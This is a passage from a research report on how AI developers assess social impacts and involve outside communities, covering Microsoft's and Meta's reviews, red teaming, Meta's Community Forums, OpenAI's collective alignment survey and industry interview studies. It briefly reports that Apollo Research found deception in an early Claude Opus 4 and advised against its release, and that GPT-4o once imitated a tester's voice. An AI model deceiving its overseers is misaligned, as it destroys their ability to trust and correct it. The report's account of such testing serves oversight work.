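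Microsoft has also said that it declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's 2023 news story *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. In 2022, it withdrew features that inferred people's emotions from their faces. Its internal reviews have therefore probably stopped some products, but it is unclear how many of the 1,900 submissions this represents. Even an exact figure might understate the effect of the reviews, because a team may drop a bad idea when it learns that the idea would need one.

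### Meta's automated reviews

Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026), written by the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products. The reviews cover privacy, safety and security across all of Meta's products, so many probably have little to do with AI systems. They are still the closest thing to a routine impact assessment that Meta describes.

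Until 2025, human reviewers did nearly all of Meta's risk assessments, and a change could not go out to users until they had approved it. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reports, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new system, the product team usually completes a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team verifies that it has met these requirements before it launches. A human still reviews some projects, for example if they involve a new kind of risk or the team wants more feedback, but not by default. According to the documents, Meta was considering automation even for assessments of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

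Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. In *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, called NPR's story a mischaracterisation and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. He said that staff write rules in advance, for instance on deleting data, that software applies them, and that a person handles anything the rules do not cover.

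The two accounts differ less than they seem to. If people write the rules, software may well apply them to thousands of minor updates more consistently than a tired reviewer would. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality will need more AI in the process, with human checks.

The questionnaire is the weak point because the people who answer it want to launch the product. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the US privacy group EPIC, adds that an assessor has to understand who will use a product and whom it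 will affect, as well as how it works. Pre-written rules would catch the interview tool's fault only if the people who wrote them had thought about speech and the product team reported that the tool scores pauses.

By March 2026, according to Protti, AI did a first pass in most cases, while experts checked its accuracy and concentrated on new and difficult problems. The goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback". He credits the programme with finding risks earlier and with "dramatically better outcomes", but gives no figures for problems found, problems missed or launches stopped. The most useful figure would be how often Meta's auditors overturn an automated decision, which the company presumably has, since it says it does the audits.

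### What other developers publish

| Developer | Main documents on social effects | Catastrophic-risk framework, first published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Assessment template and guide, yearly transparency reports | Frontier Governance Framework, 2025 |
| Google | Model cards, yearly responsible AI reports | Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 |
| Meta | Accounts of its risk reviews, human rights reports | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 |
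| Amazon | "Service cards" on intended uses, limits and fairness | Frontier Model Safety Framework, 2025 |
| OpenAI | System cards, some with tests for bias | Preparedness Framework, 2023 |
| Anthropic | System cards with tests for bias, research on how people use its models | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 |

None of the other five developers appears to publish a form like Microsoft's. They most often publish model cards and system cards, which accompany a release and describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. A card might show that a model gives stereotyped answers to 3% of the questions in a test, but it usually won't list the people the model could affect, along with the harms to each and a plan for dealing with those harms.

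The companies may well write such lists and keep them private. Google's December 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models describes "impact assessments" of benefits and harms to society, in areas such as child safety and representation, but Google did not publish the assessments. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic have obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, so they presumably carry out the regular impact assessments that the standard requires, but neither appears to publish them.

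The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, roughly measures how much developers disclose. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had also changed some of the questions. The subjects companies disclosed least about included the use and impact of models after release. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently answer most of the questions if it chooses to. Because the index rewards disclosure of any kind, a developer could score well by openly describing a poor assessment.

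### Reports on catastrophic risk

The frameworks in the right-hand column of the table are for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. They deal with whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and whether it could escape human control. People sometimes count these frameworks as impact assessments, though the subject is quite different.

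Developers usually define a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen. They test each new model for it, and if a model reaches the threshold, they have to add safeguards before release. This is stronger than Microsoft's template in one respect, because the company has written down beforehand what it must do after a bad result. But the company also sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and can revise the framework.

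These documents seldom mention particular groups of people, partly because of how they define harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and summaries of their assessments. The law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A hiring model that wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants would not meet either definition.

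The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is a little broader. It names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which to pursue.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the two kinds of assessment separate. A pandemic would threaten everyone, and a virologist can probably judge better than a tenants' group whether a model makes one more likely. Microsoft worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It applies its Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Responsible AI Standard, so a powerful model can fall under both.

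All six companies in the table adopted fairly similar catastrophic-risk frameworks within about two years. Developers have converged more on these frameworks than on social impact assessments. This is a problem when the catastrophic-risk report is the only detailed assessment a developer publishes. The same general-purpose model may be used in an interview tool, and a finding that it cannot help make a weapon is no use to the job applicants.

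### How alike the forms are

The most systematic comparison of assessment forms is now quite old. For *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (2023), Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues searched academic databases and the web and wrote to 242 organisations active in AI. They gathered 181 documents up to September 2021 and judged 38 of them to be AI impact assessments, by which they meant practical guidance on how to do an assessment. The figure therefore doesn't show how many companies had completed one.

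Only five of the 38 impact assessments came from companies or industry bodies. Sixteen came from academic institutions, nine from the public sector, five from civil society groups and three from standards or professional bodies. The formats included short blog posts, spreadsheets and long manuals. Stahl and colleagues found "some convergence" among the assessments, but no full agreement on content, structure or how to carry them out. They concluded that an assessment is best understood as a way to get people thinking and talking about the consequences of AI. This is a modest aim, and an assessment can achieve it without leading to changes in any product.

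A newer comparison is much smaller. Responsible AI Lab's *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits*, published in March 2026 by part of the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, looks at ISO/IEC 42001 and two Canadian government tools. It finds four common gaps:

- few numerical tests of fairness;
- no meaningful input from affected people;
- too little attention to what happens after deployment;
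- too little measurement of benefits.

The lab was introducing its own 60-question framework, so it had a reason to stress the faults of the others. It did not examine any developer's form, but its list is useful for checking Microsoft's form.

The 2022 template has a column for benefits to each stakeholder, which teams describe but do not have to measure. It also requires yearly updates, and the Standard behind it requires monitoring after release. For fairness, the template requires only a written explanation, but the Standard requires teams to evaluate the system where fairness goals apply.

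The criticism is correct about input from affected people. A team can complete every field in the template, from the list of communities to the final signature, without talking to anyone outside Microsoft.

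## How AI developers involve outside communities in testing

AI developers regularly hire outside experts to test their models, and some ask the public how AI should behave. Few of their published programmes involve affected communities in testing products. In all the programmes below, the developer decides what to do with the results.

| Programme | Who takes part | At what stage | What they decide | What the public can see |
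| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Paid specialists | Mostly before a release | How to attack the model, within topics OpenAI picks | Summaries in system cards |
| HealthBench (OpenAI) | 262 doctors | Building a test for any model | What a good answer contains | The test and models' scores |
| IndQA (OpenAI) | 261 Indian experts | Building a test for any model | The questions and how to mark them | A description and models' scores |
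| Meta's Community Forums | Samples of the general public | While Meta plans products and policies | Nothing directly; they give opinions | Full survey results, some effects on products |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 members of the public | After OpenAI has written its rules | Nothing directly; they rank answers | The data, some changes adopted and refused |

### Outside red teamers

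OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in September 2023, after using outside experts to test GPT-4. It invited applications from people in fields including chemistry, education and linguistics, and offered to pay them for their work, which could take as little as five to ten hours a year. Members often have to sign confidentiality agreements, so the public mostly learns about their work from OpenAI.

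The August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that can speak, describes outside testing in unusual detail. According to the card, more than 100 people from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of the model from March to June. In one recorded test, the model suddenly exclaimed "No!" and continued in an imitation of the tester's voice. The safeguards listed in the card include restricting the model to preset voices and using a filter to cut it off if its voice drifts from them.

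A year later, OpenAI reported using more than 400 outside testers and experts for GPT-5. Testing priorities included bioweapons, the planning of violent attacks and ways to bypass the model's safeguards. These subjects call for specialists, and OpenAI used people with experience in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to test for attack planning. But a programme like this would find the fault in the interview tool only by chance, because even if the testers come from many countries, nobody chose them for what they know about being rejected for a job.

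Anthropic's system cards tend to name the organisations that did the testing, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. One of the clearer examples of outside testing affecting a release involves Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, tested an early version in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in the system card and said that it had largely fixed the problem in the final model. Apollo's advice would have been awkward to ignore because the group had specialist skills and a public reputation, which a panel of job applicants would lack.

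Developers have supplied models for members of the public to attack at events run by other organisations, such as one at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023 and Singapore's red-teaming challenge in 2024.

### Tests written by doctors and cultural experts

Outsiders have more influence when they write the test. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 doctors who had practised across 60 countries wrote over 48,000 criteria for judging a chatbot's answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion carries points, so an answer might gain points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and lose points for inventing a dose. Another AI model checks each answer against the criteria.

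OpenAI can rerun HealthBench on each new model, which it can't do with a written report, and it included HealthBench results in GPT-5's system card. OpenAI also published the test, so other developers can use it.

HealthBench draws on doctors' expertise but not on the views of patients, who bear the consequences of bad medical advice. The two groups will often agree, since patients also want accurate answers. But a patient might object that an answer assumes she can afford a specialist, or that it treats her pain as anxiety. Some doctors would think of these objections too, especially those who work in poor areas.

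IndQA, from November 2025, comes closer to involving a community. Its 261 contributors, who include journalists, scholars and artists, wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages about Indian culture and everyday life, along with the criteria for marking the answers. Most of them presumably belong to the cultures they wrote about. But OpenAI recruited them for their expertise, whereas the researchers who worked with Kerala residents on images of their culture wanted the preferences of ordinary community members. OpenAI also made the final selection of questions, keeping only those that most of its own strongest models failed.

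In both projects, outsiders decided what counts as a good answer, but not what score a model needs before OpenAI can release it.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta consults people who represent the general public. It runs its Community Forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forums use deliberative polling, which surveys people before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it.

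Meta describes the process in a public account that it updated in June 2026:

1. Meta picks a subject that is important, involves hard trade-offs and affects more than one product.
2. Stanford and polling firms recruit a representative sample in each country. Participants get help with equipment, internet access and childcare if they need it.
3. Participants study briefing materials, which Stanford and other outside experts help to write.
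4. They talk in online groups of eight to ten, with software managing the discussion, and put questions to a panel of experts.
5. They take the survey again. Stanford publishes the results, and Meta's staff discuss what to do about them.

The first two forums, in 2022, were about climate misinformation and about bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023 Meta asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide generative AI. A year later it asked 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user. It held two more forums in India and the United States in November 2025, one with 550 people on wearable devices and another with 503 people on agents.

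The most specific result comes from the forum on bullying, which Meta credits with a "direct role" in adding mute assist, an automatic speech-detection tool for people who build public virtual worlds. The effects of the AI forums are vaguer. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the 2023 forum guided features that tell users about AI activity, informed the company's strategy on chatbot memory, and helped designers choose a more neutral default experience for agents.

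It is hard to know how much of this Meta would have done anyway. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use people's past conversations, as long as users know. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in early 2024, so Meta had a strong commercial reason to do the same. The forum may have had more influence on the condition that users know.

Meta also chooses the questions. In 2024 one was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which presupposes that they should. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports broad support for personalised AI. Participants may well have thought this, but personalisation also benefits Meta, which sells targeted advertising, and a more sceptical organiser would have asked whether people wanted it at all.

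A more basic limitation of the forums as a form of testing is that participants discuss a subject using briefing materials and do not try to find faults in a particular product. They could usefully advise the maker of the interview tool to let applicants ask for a human interviewer, but they could not discover that the tool marks people down for pauses.

The 2025 forum on agents was a joint project of Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance, according to *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it.

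That finding is specific enough for a company to act on. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, an account updated four months after the event, names no product that any of the six companies changed as a result. Four months may be too short for such changes, since Meta says its forums often deal with long-term questions. The company has promised to publish updates on the forums' effects.

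### OpenAI's grants and early surveys

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for outside teams to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It said the results would not be binding on the company for the time being. The programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded ten teams across 12 countries, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). One team, from the Philippine news organisation Rappler, combined online and in-person discussions. Another developed a way to condense thousands of written opinions into a few statements that fairly represent the whole group.

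The teams ran into problems that anyone consulting the public about AI will probably face. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey paper that covers several of these efforts, lists frequent shifts in public opinion, bias in who takes part, and the difficulty of combining views on polarising issues. If opinions shift quickly, rules based on one public survey may be out of date when the next model comes out.

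In January 2024 OpenAI announced a team to continue this work, which came to focus on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people that influenced some changes to the Model Spec. The company published a fuller exercise that August.

### The 2025 collective alignment survey

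OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

Each participant reviewed between five and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer. They saw four possible answers to each request, three written by an AI model to reflect different opinions about how to respond and one from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices, rated criteria that OpenAI had written in advance, and could add their own. They did not read the Model Spec.

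OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker" to test whether these preferences matched its rules. The ranker was an AI model (GPT-5 Thinking in the main analysis) instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

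The 80% figure probably somewhat overstates how popular the rules are. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had earlier been trained on human preference data, so it may have picked some of the same answers as the participants because of that training rather than the Model Spec. The rules are also vague enough that another model might apply them differently.

OpenAI then used two methods to look for changes to the rules that would close the biggest gaps. In the first, an AI model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording, and tested whether it made the ranker agree with participants more often. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed. For example, the researcher could infer that participants would want a chatbot to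 pick up on indirect signs that someone was suicidal. However, the second method wouldn't work with a million participants, because a researcher couldn't read all their responses.

Finally, OpenAI staff weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants could not see. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

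### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

One of the adopted changes concerned political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text kept this condition but allowed content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, including a particular politician, party or campaign. This makes it clearer that the rules permit a user to request a speech in favour of a named candidate.

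OpenAI classes a change as a clarification if participants wanted something its principles already supported but the wording had left unclear. The new political text seems to fit this description. Two proposals that would have allowed more than the existing rules did less well:

- Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
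- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already agreed in principle, but deferred the change until it had done more research and product work.

LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the two proposals the same way and notes that people may not fully consider safety during a brief ranking exercise.

This is a good defence of the refusal, since someone comparing four answers to one request has no reason to think about what happens if a campaign sends ten million personalised messages. But OpenAI designed the exercise so that participants judged each answer on its own, without weighing erotica against the safety of children, for instance. It then cited such wider risks as a reason for caution about what participants wanted. A forum like Meta's, with briefing materials and time for discussion, would have let participants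 consider the risks themselves.

Public input also has less influence on the most important rules. The Model Spec ranks its instructions by authority, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to instructions with more authority. This makes sense for a ban on helping to build weapons, but it means the public mainly influences the defaults.

The survey went further than most published exercises toward showing an effect on harm, since OpenAI collected opinions, reported disagreements and said what it did about some of them. But a change to the Model Spec may not change how models behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that training may lag behind the text and that models do not yet fully follow it. Comparing how models answered political requests before and after the new wording would provide better evidence.

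### Turning the public's views into a test

In January 2026, OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the criteria that participants in the same survey had rated and written into a public dataset, which anyone can use to score a model's answers. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. One request comes from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn him about the legal risks and to challenge the stereotype that women are too emotional to lead.

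To test whether the scores reflected people's preferences, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Of these people, 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were new. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. The scores therefore predict the average view fairly well, but many individuals disagree with that view.

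The dataset has a full version, which keeps criteria that contradict each other, and a short version, which keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a criterion that the answer give relevant Islamic context and another that it leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The short version contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

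This is a problem when such surveys are used to represent affected communities. OpenAI recruited participants from the general public, and on average about 17 of them contributed to the criteria for each request. If one of them has personal experience of the subject, she still has only one vote, and her criterion may be dropped.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has a document similar to the Model Spec, which it calls a constitution. When it published a new version in January 2026, it said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. It does not appear to have held a public consultation. The company had tried one in 2023 with an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a research model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the principles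 was later used to train a public model.

Google DeepMind's STELA project, published in 2024, was smaller but came closer to consulting affected communities. Researchers held group discussions with people from underserved communities in the United States about what rules a chatbot should follow. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) notes the "narrower participation scope" of projects like STELA, which had 44 participants, compared with surveys of a thousand or more. But 44 people with time to explain their experiences may reveal problems that a larger survey misses. The paper's more serious criticism is that participants in both large and small projects give input but have no power over the final model.

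### The Democracy Levels framework

The Democracy Levels framework by Ovadya and colleagues can be used to measure that power. It rates how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process, and is loosely based on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people.

| Level | What happens to the public's input |
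| --- | --- |
| 0 | There is none; the company writes the rules |
| 1 | The company asks for recommendations when it wants them, and interprets them as it likes |
| 2 | The public process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure or criteria set in advance |
| 3 | The company cannot veto the rules, unless they turn out to be unworkable |
| 4 | A binding process starts automatically in certain conditions, for example when the company is about to deploy a new model |
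| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues give Meta's Community Forums a low rating, Level 1, because the forums only inform the company's decisions. Hostility to the forums is unlikely to explain the rating, since two co-authors worked at Meta and the paper argues for democratic processes.

OpenAI's collective alignment work also belongs at Level 1. OpenAI decided when to hold the survey, chose the requests and turned the responses into proposals. According to OpenAI, staff from across the company approve the final updates to the Model Spec. The project produced specific wording, as Level 2 requires, but OpenAI would also have had to set out in advance how it could reject a proposal, and adopt all other proposals by default. It could have done this while keeping its veto, for example by announcing before the survey that it would reject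 any change that made mass political targeting easier.

On Arnstein's ladder, both programmes would count as consultation. The newer framework adds separate criteria for the quality of the process, including whether participants are representative, well informed and able to deliberate, and whether their conclusions are specific enough to carry out. Meta's forums do better on information and deliberation, while OpenAI's survey produced proposals that were easier to implement.

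A higher level is not always better. If OpenAI had bound itself to the results of its survey, it would have had to allow tailored political content, even though participants had never discussed the issue with an expert or each other. Ovadya and colleagues warn about the risk of committing to a poorly made decision.

A process can also have a lot of power without representing the public. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews decisions about what people may post, reaches Level 4 because its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its members are not a representative sample of users. The board shows that a large technology company can choose to give up some decisions, though neither Meta nor OpenAI has done so with the AI programmes above.

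### Which programmes recur

Outside red teaming is the most routine practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic have used it for successive major releases. Meta held at least one Community Forum every year from 2022 to 2025. The industry-wide forum may also become regular, as Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a second one for 2026, with more companies. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence AI, joined the 2025 forum. It also asked about agents in Global Dialogues, its own series of international surveys, as it describes in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

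OpenAI has sought public input several times, through the 2023 grants, the pilot studies, the 2025 survey and the follow-up with many of the same people. In March 2026 it said it was still investing in collective alignment. But each exercise had a different design, and OpenAI has not published a schedule or commitment to consult the public before releasing a new version of the Model Spec.

Democratic Inputs, Collective Constitutional AI and STELA each seem to have run once. HealthBench and IndQA fall between one-time and ongoing participation, because OpenAI can reuse the tests without consulting the doctors or cultural experts again.

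Ovadya and colleagues observe that most leading AI organisations have begun experimenting with democratic processes, which is true of all four developers discussed above. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that such efforts "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted". This slightly understates what OpenAI did, since it changed its rules, but little of this work has become routine. The regular programmes recruit either specialists or a cross-section of the public, and none brings back the same affected group, such as job applicants who stammer, to test each new version of a product.

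## What surveys and interviews show about everyday practice

The publicised programmes come from a handful of large developers. Researchers have mostly studied other firms, and less prominent products, by asking the people who work there. Written assessments now seem fairly common in large companies. Outside testing is common too, but it usually means trying out a nearly finished product on its users. Companies seldom involve people who are affected by a system but do not use it.

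### A review of 161 studies

The broadest evidence comes from the review by Deng and eight co-authors. They looked for peer-reviewed studies of how people in industry handle "responsible AI", a term that includes fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. They searched databases, then followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only studies of people who work on AI in companies, which excluded papers that only propose a tool.

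Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews as their main method, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys featured in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Researchers observed and questioned people as they worked in only three studies, and only two included controlled experiments. The review's evidence therefore consists largely of what staff told researchers about their own jobs.

Staff seem to have become more aware of issues such as fairness and transparency. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of these as relevant to their work, while in later studies people in many different roles could explain why they mattered. Some of this change may reflect differences between the samples. The best evidence against that explanation comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt that the industry had come to take AI ethics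 more seriously.

The review covers research only up to August 2025. Most of its studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applicants, and only nine had participants in Asia. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose practices may differ from those of established technology firms.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI and has a reputation to protect, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review. But they are blunt about the industry's failings. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

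### Documentation becomes routine

In studies published up to 2022, companies often had no proper record of how they had designed, trained and tested a system. In one field study, for example, teams struggled to explain a model's outputs because nobody had written down how they chose its inputs or measures of success.

More recent studies describe documentation as a standard task, often with designated staff. Some companies keep databases of failures that users have reported, and some employees have performance targets that include documentation. Fairness testing has also become more routine. Staff used to discover biases by chance or raise them in "water cooler conversations", but many now follow a set procedure, and some teams look for possible biases before they start building.

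This trend is only indirect evidence about impact assessments, because documentation covers much more than impact assessments. A team could keep excellent records of its training data without asking whom the system might harm. More relevant evidence comes from reports that some firms have turned voluntary principles into mandatory checklists, or check that an AI tool meets risk thresholds before deploying it.

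Practitioners in several studies worried that the paperwork was becoming a compliance exercise. They often had too little time or too few colleagues to do it well. Teams followed different standards, responsibility for documents was unclear, and frequent model updates soon made the documents out of date. Start-ups had the most trouble, since they were struggling to survive and had no dedicated staff.

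Lack of expertise also makes assessments worse. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. The developer of the hypothetical interview tool could do the same with its results for men and women, and produce a fairness section that looks impressive but leaves out stammering.

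### How companies carry out assessments

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) is the most detailed account of impact assessments across companies. Berrick wrote it for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit with many corporate members. The project consulted more than 60 companies in 2024 through a workshop, other meetings and individual interviews, and promised them anonymity.

Berrick found that companies typically take four steps, though not always in the same order. If the supermarket chain followed them before buying the interview tool, it would:

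1. start an assessment, perhaps because of a law or because it is using AI for a new purpose;
2. gather information about the tool, such as how the developer trained it and which applicants it will score;
3. weigh the risks against the benefits, possibly on a grid that rates each as high, medium or low;
4. choose safeguards, test whether they work, and decide whether to go ahead.

Many companies repeat the assessment at several points, such as during design, before launch and after a major change. Most consider unintended uses as well as intended ones. To save work, some write one assessment for several similar uses, but they have little guidance on how similar the uses need to be.

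Companies often get stuck at the second step because someone else holds the information they need. The developer may regard it as a trade secret, or the supermarket may be dealing with a salesperson who doesn't know how the tool works. One company told Berrick that it gets better answers when it cites its legal obligations and the risk to the supplier's reputation. Some companies also look less closely at products from well-known suppliers, so many customers could miss a fault in a popular model.

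Companies also find it hard to tell whether their safeguards have reduced a risk enough. Some harms have no agreed measure, and tests before launch may not predict what happens afterwards. For example, a chatbot may produce few stereotypes in testing but more once the public uses it in ways the testers did not expect.

The companies differ most in how they handle uses they consider high-risk. Several have committees with members from legal, security, ethics and other teams, and at some the chief executive may get involved. But business leaders under pressure to adopt AI may resist a warning that a use is very risky and ask the risk managers to focus on safeguards instead. In those companies, the warning reaches someone with authority who has already decided to go ahead.

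Companies also use these assessments to protect themselves. A company with valuable trade secrets may focus on whether an AI project could leak them. The supermarket could complete a thorough assessment of this kind and learn a lot about its legal risks but very little about how the tool affects applicants.

The Future of Privacy Forum's study is good evidence of how assessments work in companies that do them, but it doesn't show how many companies do. The Forum announced that it had "surveyed" more than 60 stakeholders, but Berrick refers to "many", "most" or "some" organisations without giving counts. He also reports on developers and deployers together. Companies that joined a privacy group and came to a workshop on impact assessments are probably more likely than others to write them.

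### What adoption figures measure

According to the announcement of an online event, IAPP's *Report on responsible AI and privacy governance* (2023), 40% of organisations build their algorithmic impact assessments on top of their privacy assessments. The announcement gives no sample size. The figure probably comes from IAPP's *Privacy and AI Governance Report*, which drew on workshops and on interviews in six industries, including banking, retail and staffing.

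The figure measures how organisations put their assessments together, not how many carry them out. The other 60% might write separate AI assessments or none at all. Building on a privacy assessment could mean anything from fully analysing harms to adding two questions to an existing form.

A much larger 2024 survey by Bughin covered more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. According to Deng and colleagues, the executives broadly agreed that companies had policies on responsible AI. But companies struggled to apply big technology firms' published guidelines because these did not match the stages of their own development work. An executive may know that a policy exists without knowing whether developers followed it, so the survey is better evidence that companies have adopted policies than that they carry out assessments.

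### Early interviews on participation

Research on participation in AI companies usually starts from *Going public*, a small study by Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023). Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine people at commercial AI companies and three outside experts. They chose many of the interviewees for their known interest in participation or responsible AI.

Even so, most interviewees had little to report. When asked what methods they had used, they tended to list ones they had heard of. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally experts rather than members of the public, about a product's design or usability. Groves and colleagues concluded that AI companies probably made little use of participation, but acknowledged that some interviewees might not have known about their employer's projects or felt free to discuss them.

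The interviewees gave several reasons. Participation costs money and takes time, and it was often unclear who in the company was responsible for it. Companies also had little incentive to publish what they learned, partly because they might give away commercially useful information. With general-purpose models, it was also hard to decide whom to invite because companies did not know what people would use the models for.

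One interviewee from a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described how a token consultation could become an excuse: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

### Users test products late

Companies now involve users more in evaluating AI products. Deng and colleagues found little evidence of user involvement in studies from before 2022, but later studies describe users helping to test, audit and red-team products. Some companies also pass complaints from customer service to the staff who audit their systems.

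However, users rarely deal directly with the people who build the system. A user experience researcher typically talks to users and reports back, usually after the main features are final. At that stage, the developer of the interview tool could still reword a confusing instruction, but it would be reluctant to stop scoring pauses if the whole product depended on those scores.

Managers are often nervous about showing unfinished products to outsiders. Companies also struggle to recruit from particular groups, especially marginalised ones, because there are limits on collecting demographic data and reaching people takes effort. Experts are expensive and busy, and teams in two of the studies wanted their help evaluating a model but could not fit them into the schedule or the budget.

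The review finds that the outsiders companies most often involve are users, experts and the workers who label training data. For the interview tool, these would be recruiters, perhaps some occupational psychologists, and the people who labelled the recordings. Job applicants would not be included, although they have the most to lose.

### Companies rarely involve affected non-users

The best figures on who takes part come from *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), which surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one specific system the respondent had worked on, which makes it harder to answer by citing good intentions or general company policy.

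| Group | Respondents who said their system affects the group | Respondents who involved the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By comparison, 58% involved typical users. Kallina and colleagues tested whether respondents were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. But 4% of 130 is only about five people, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference.

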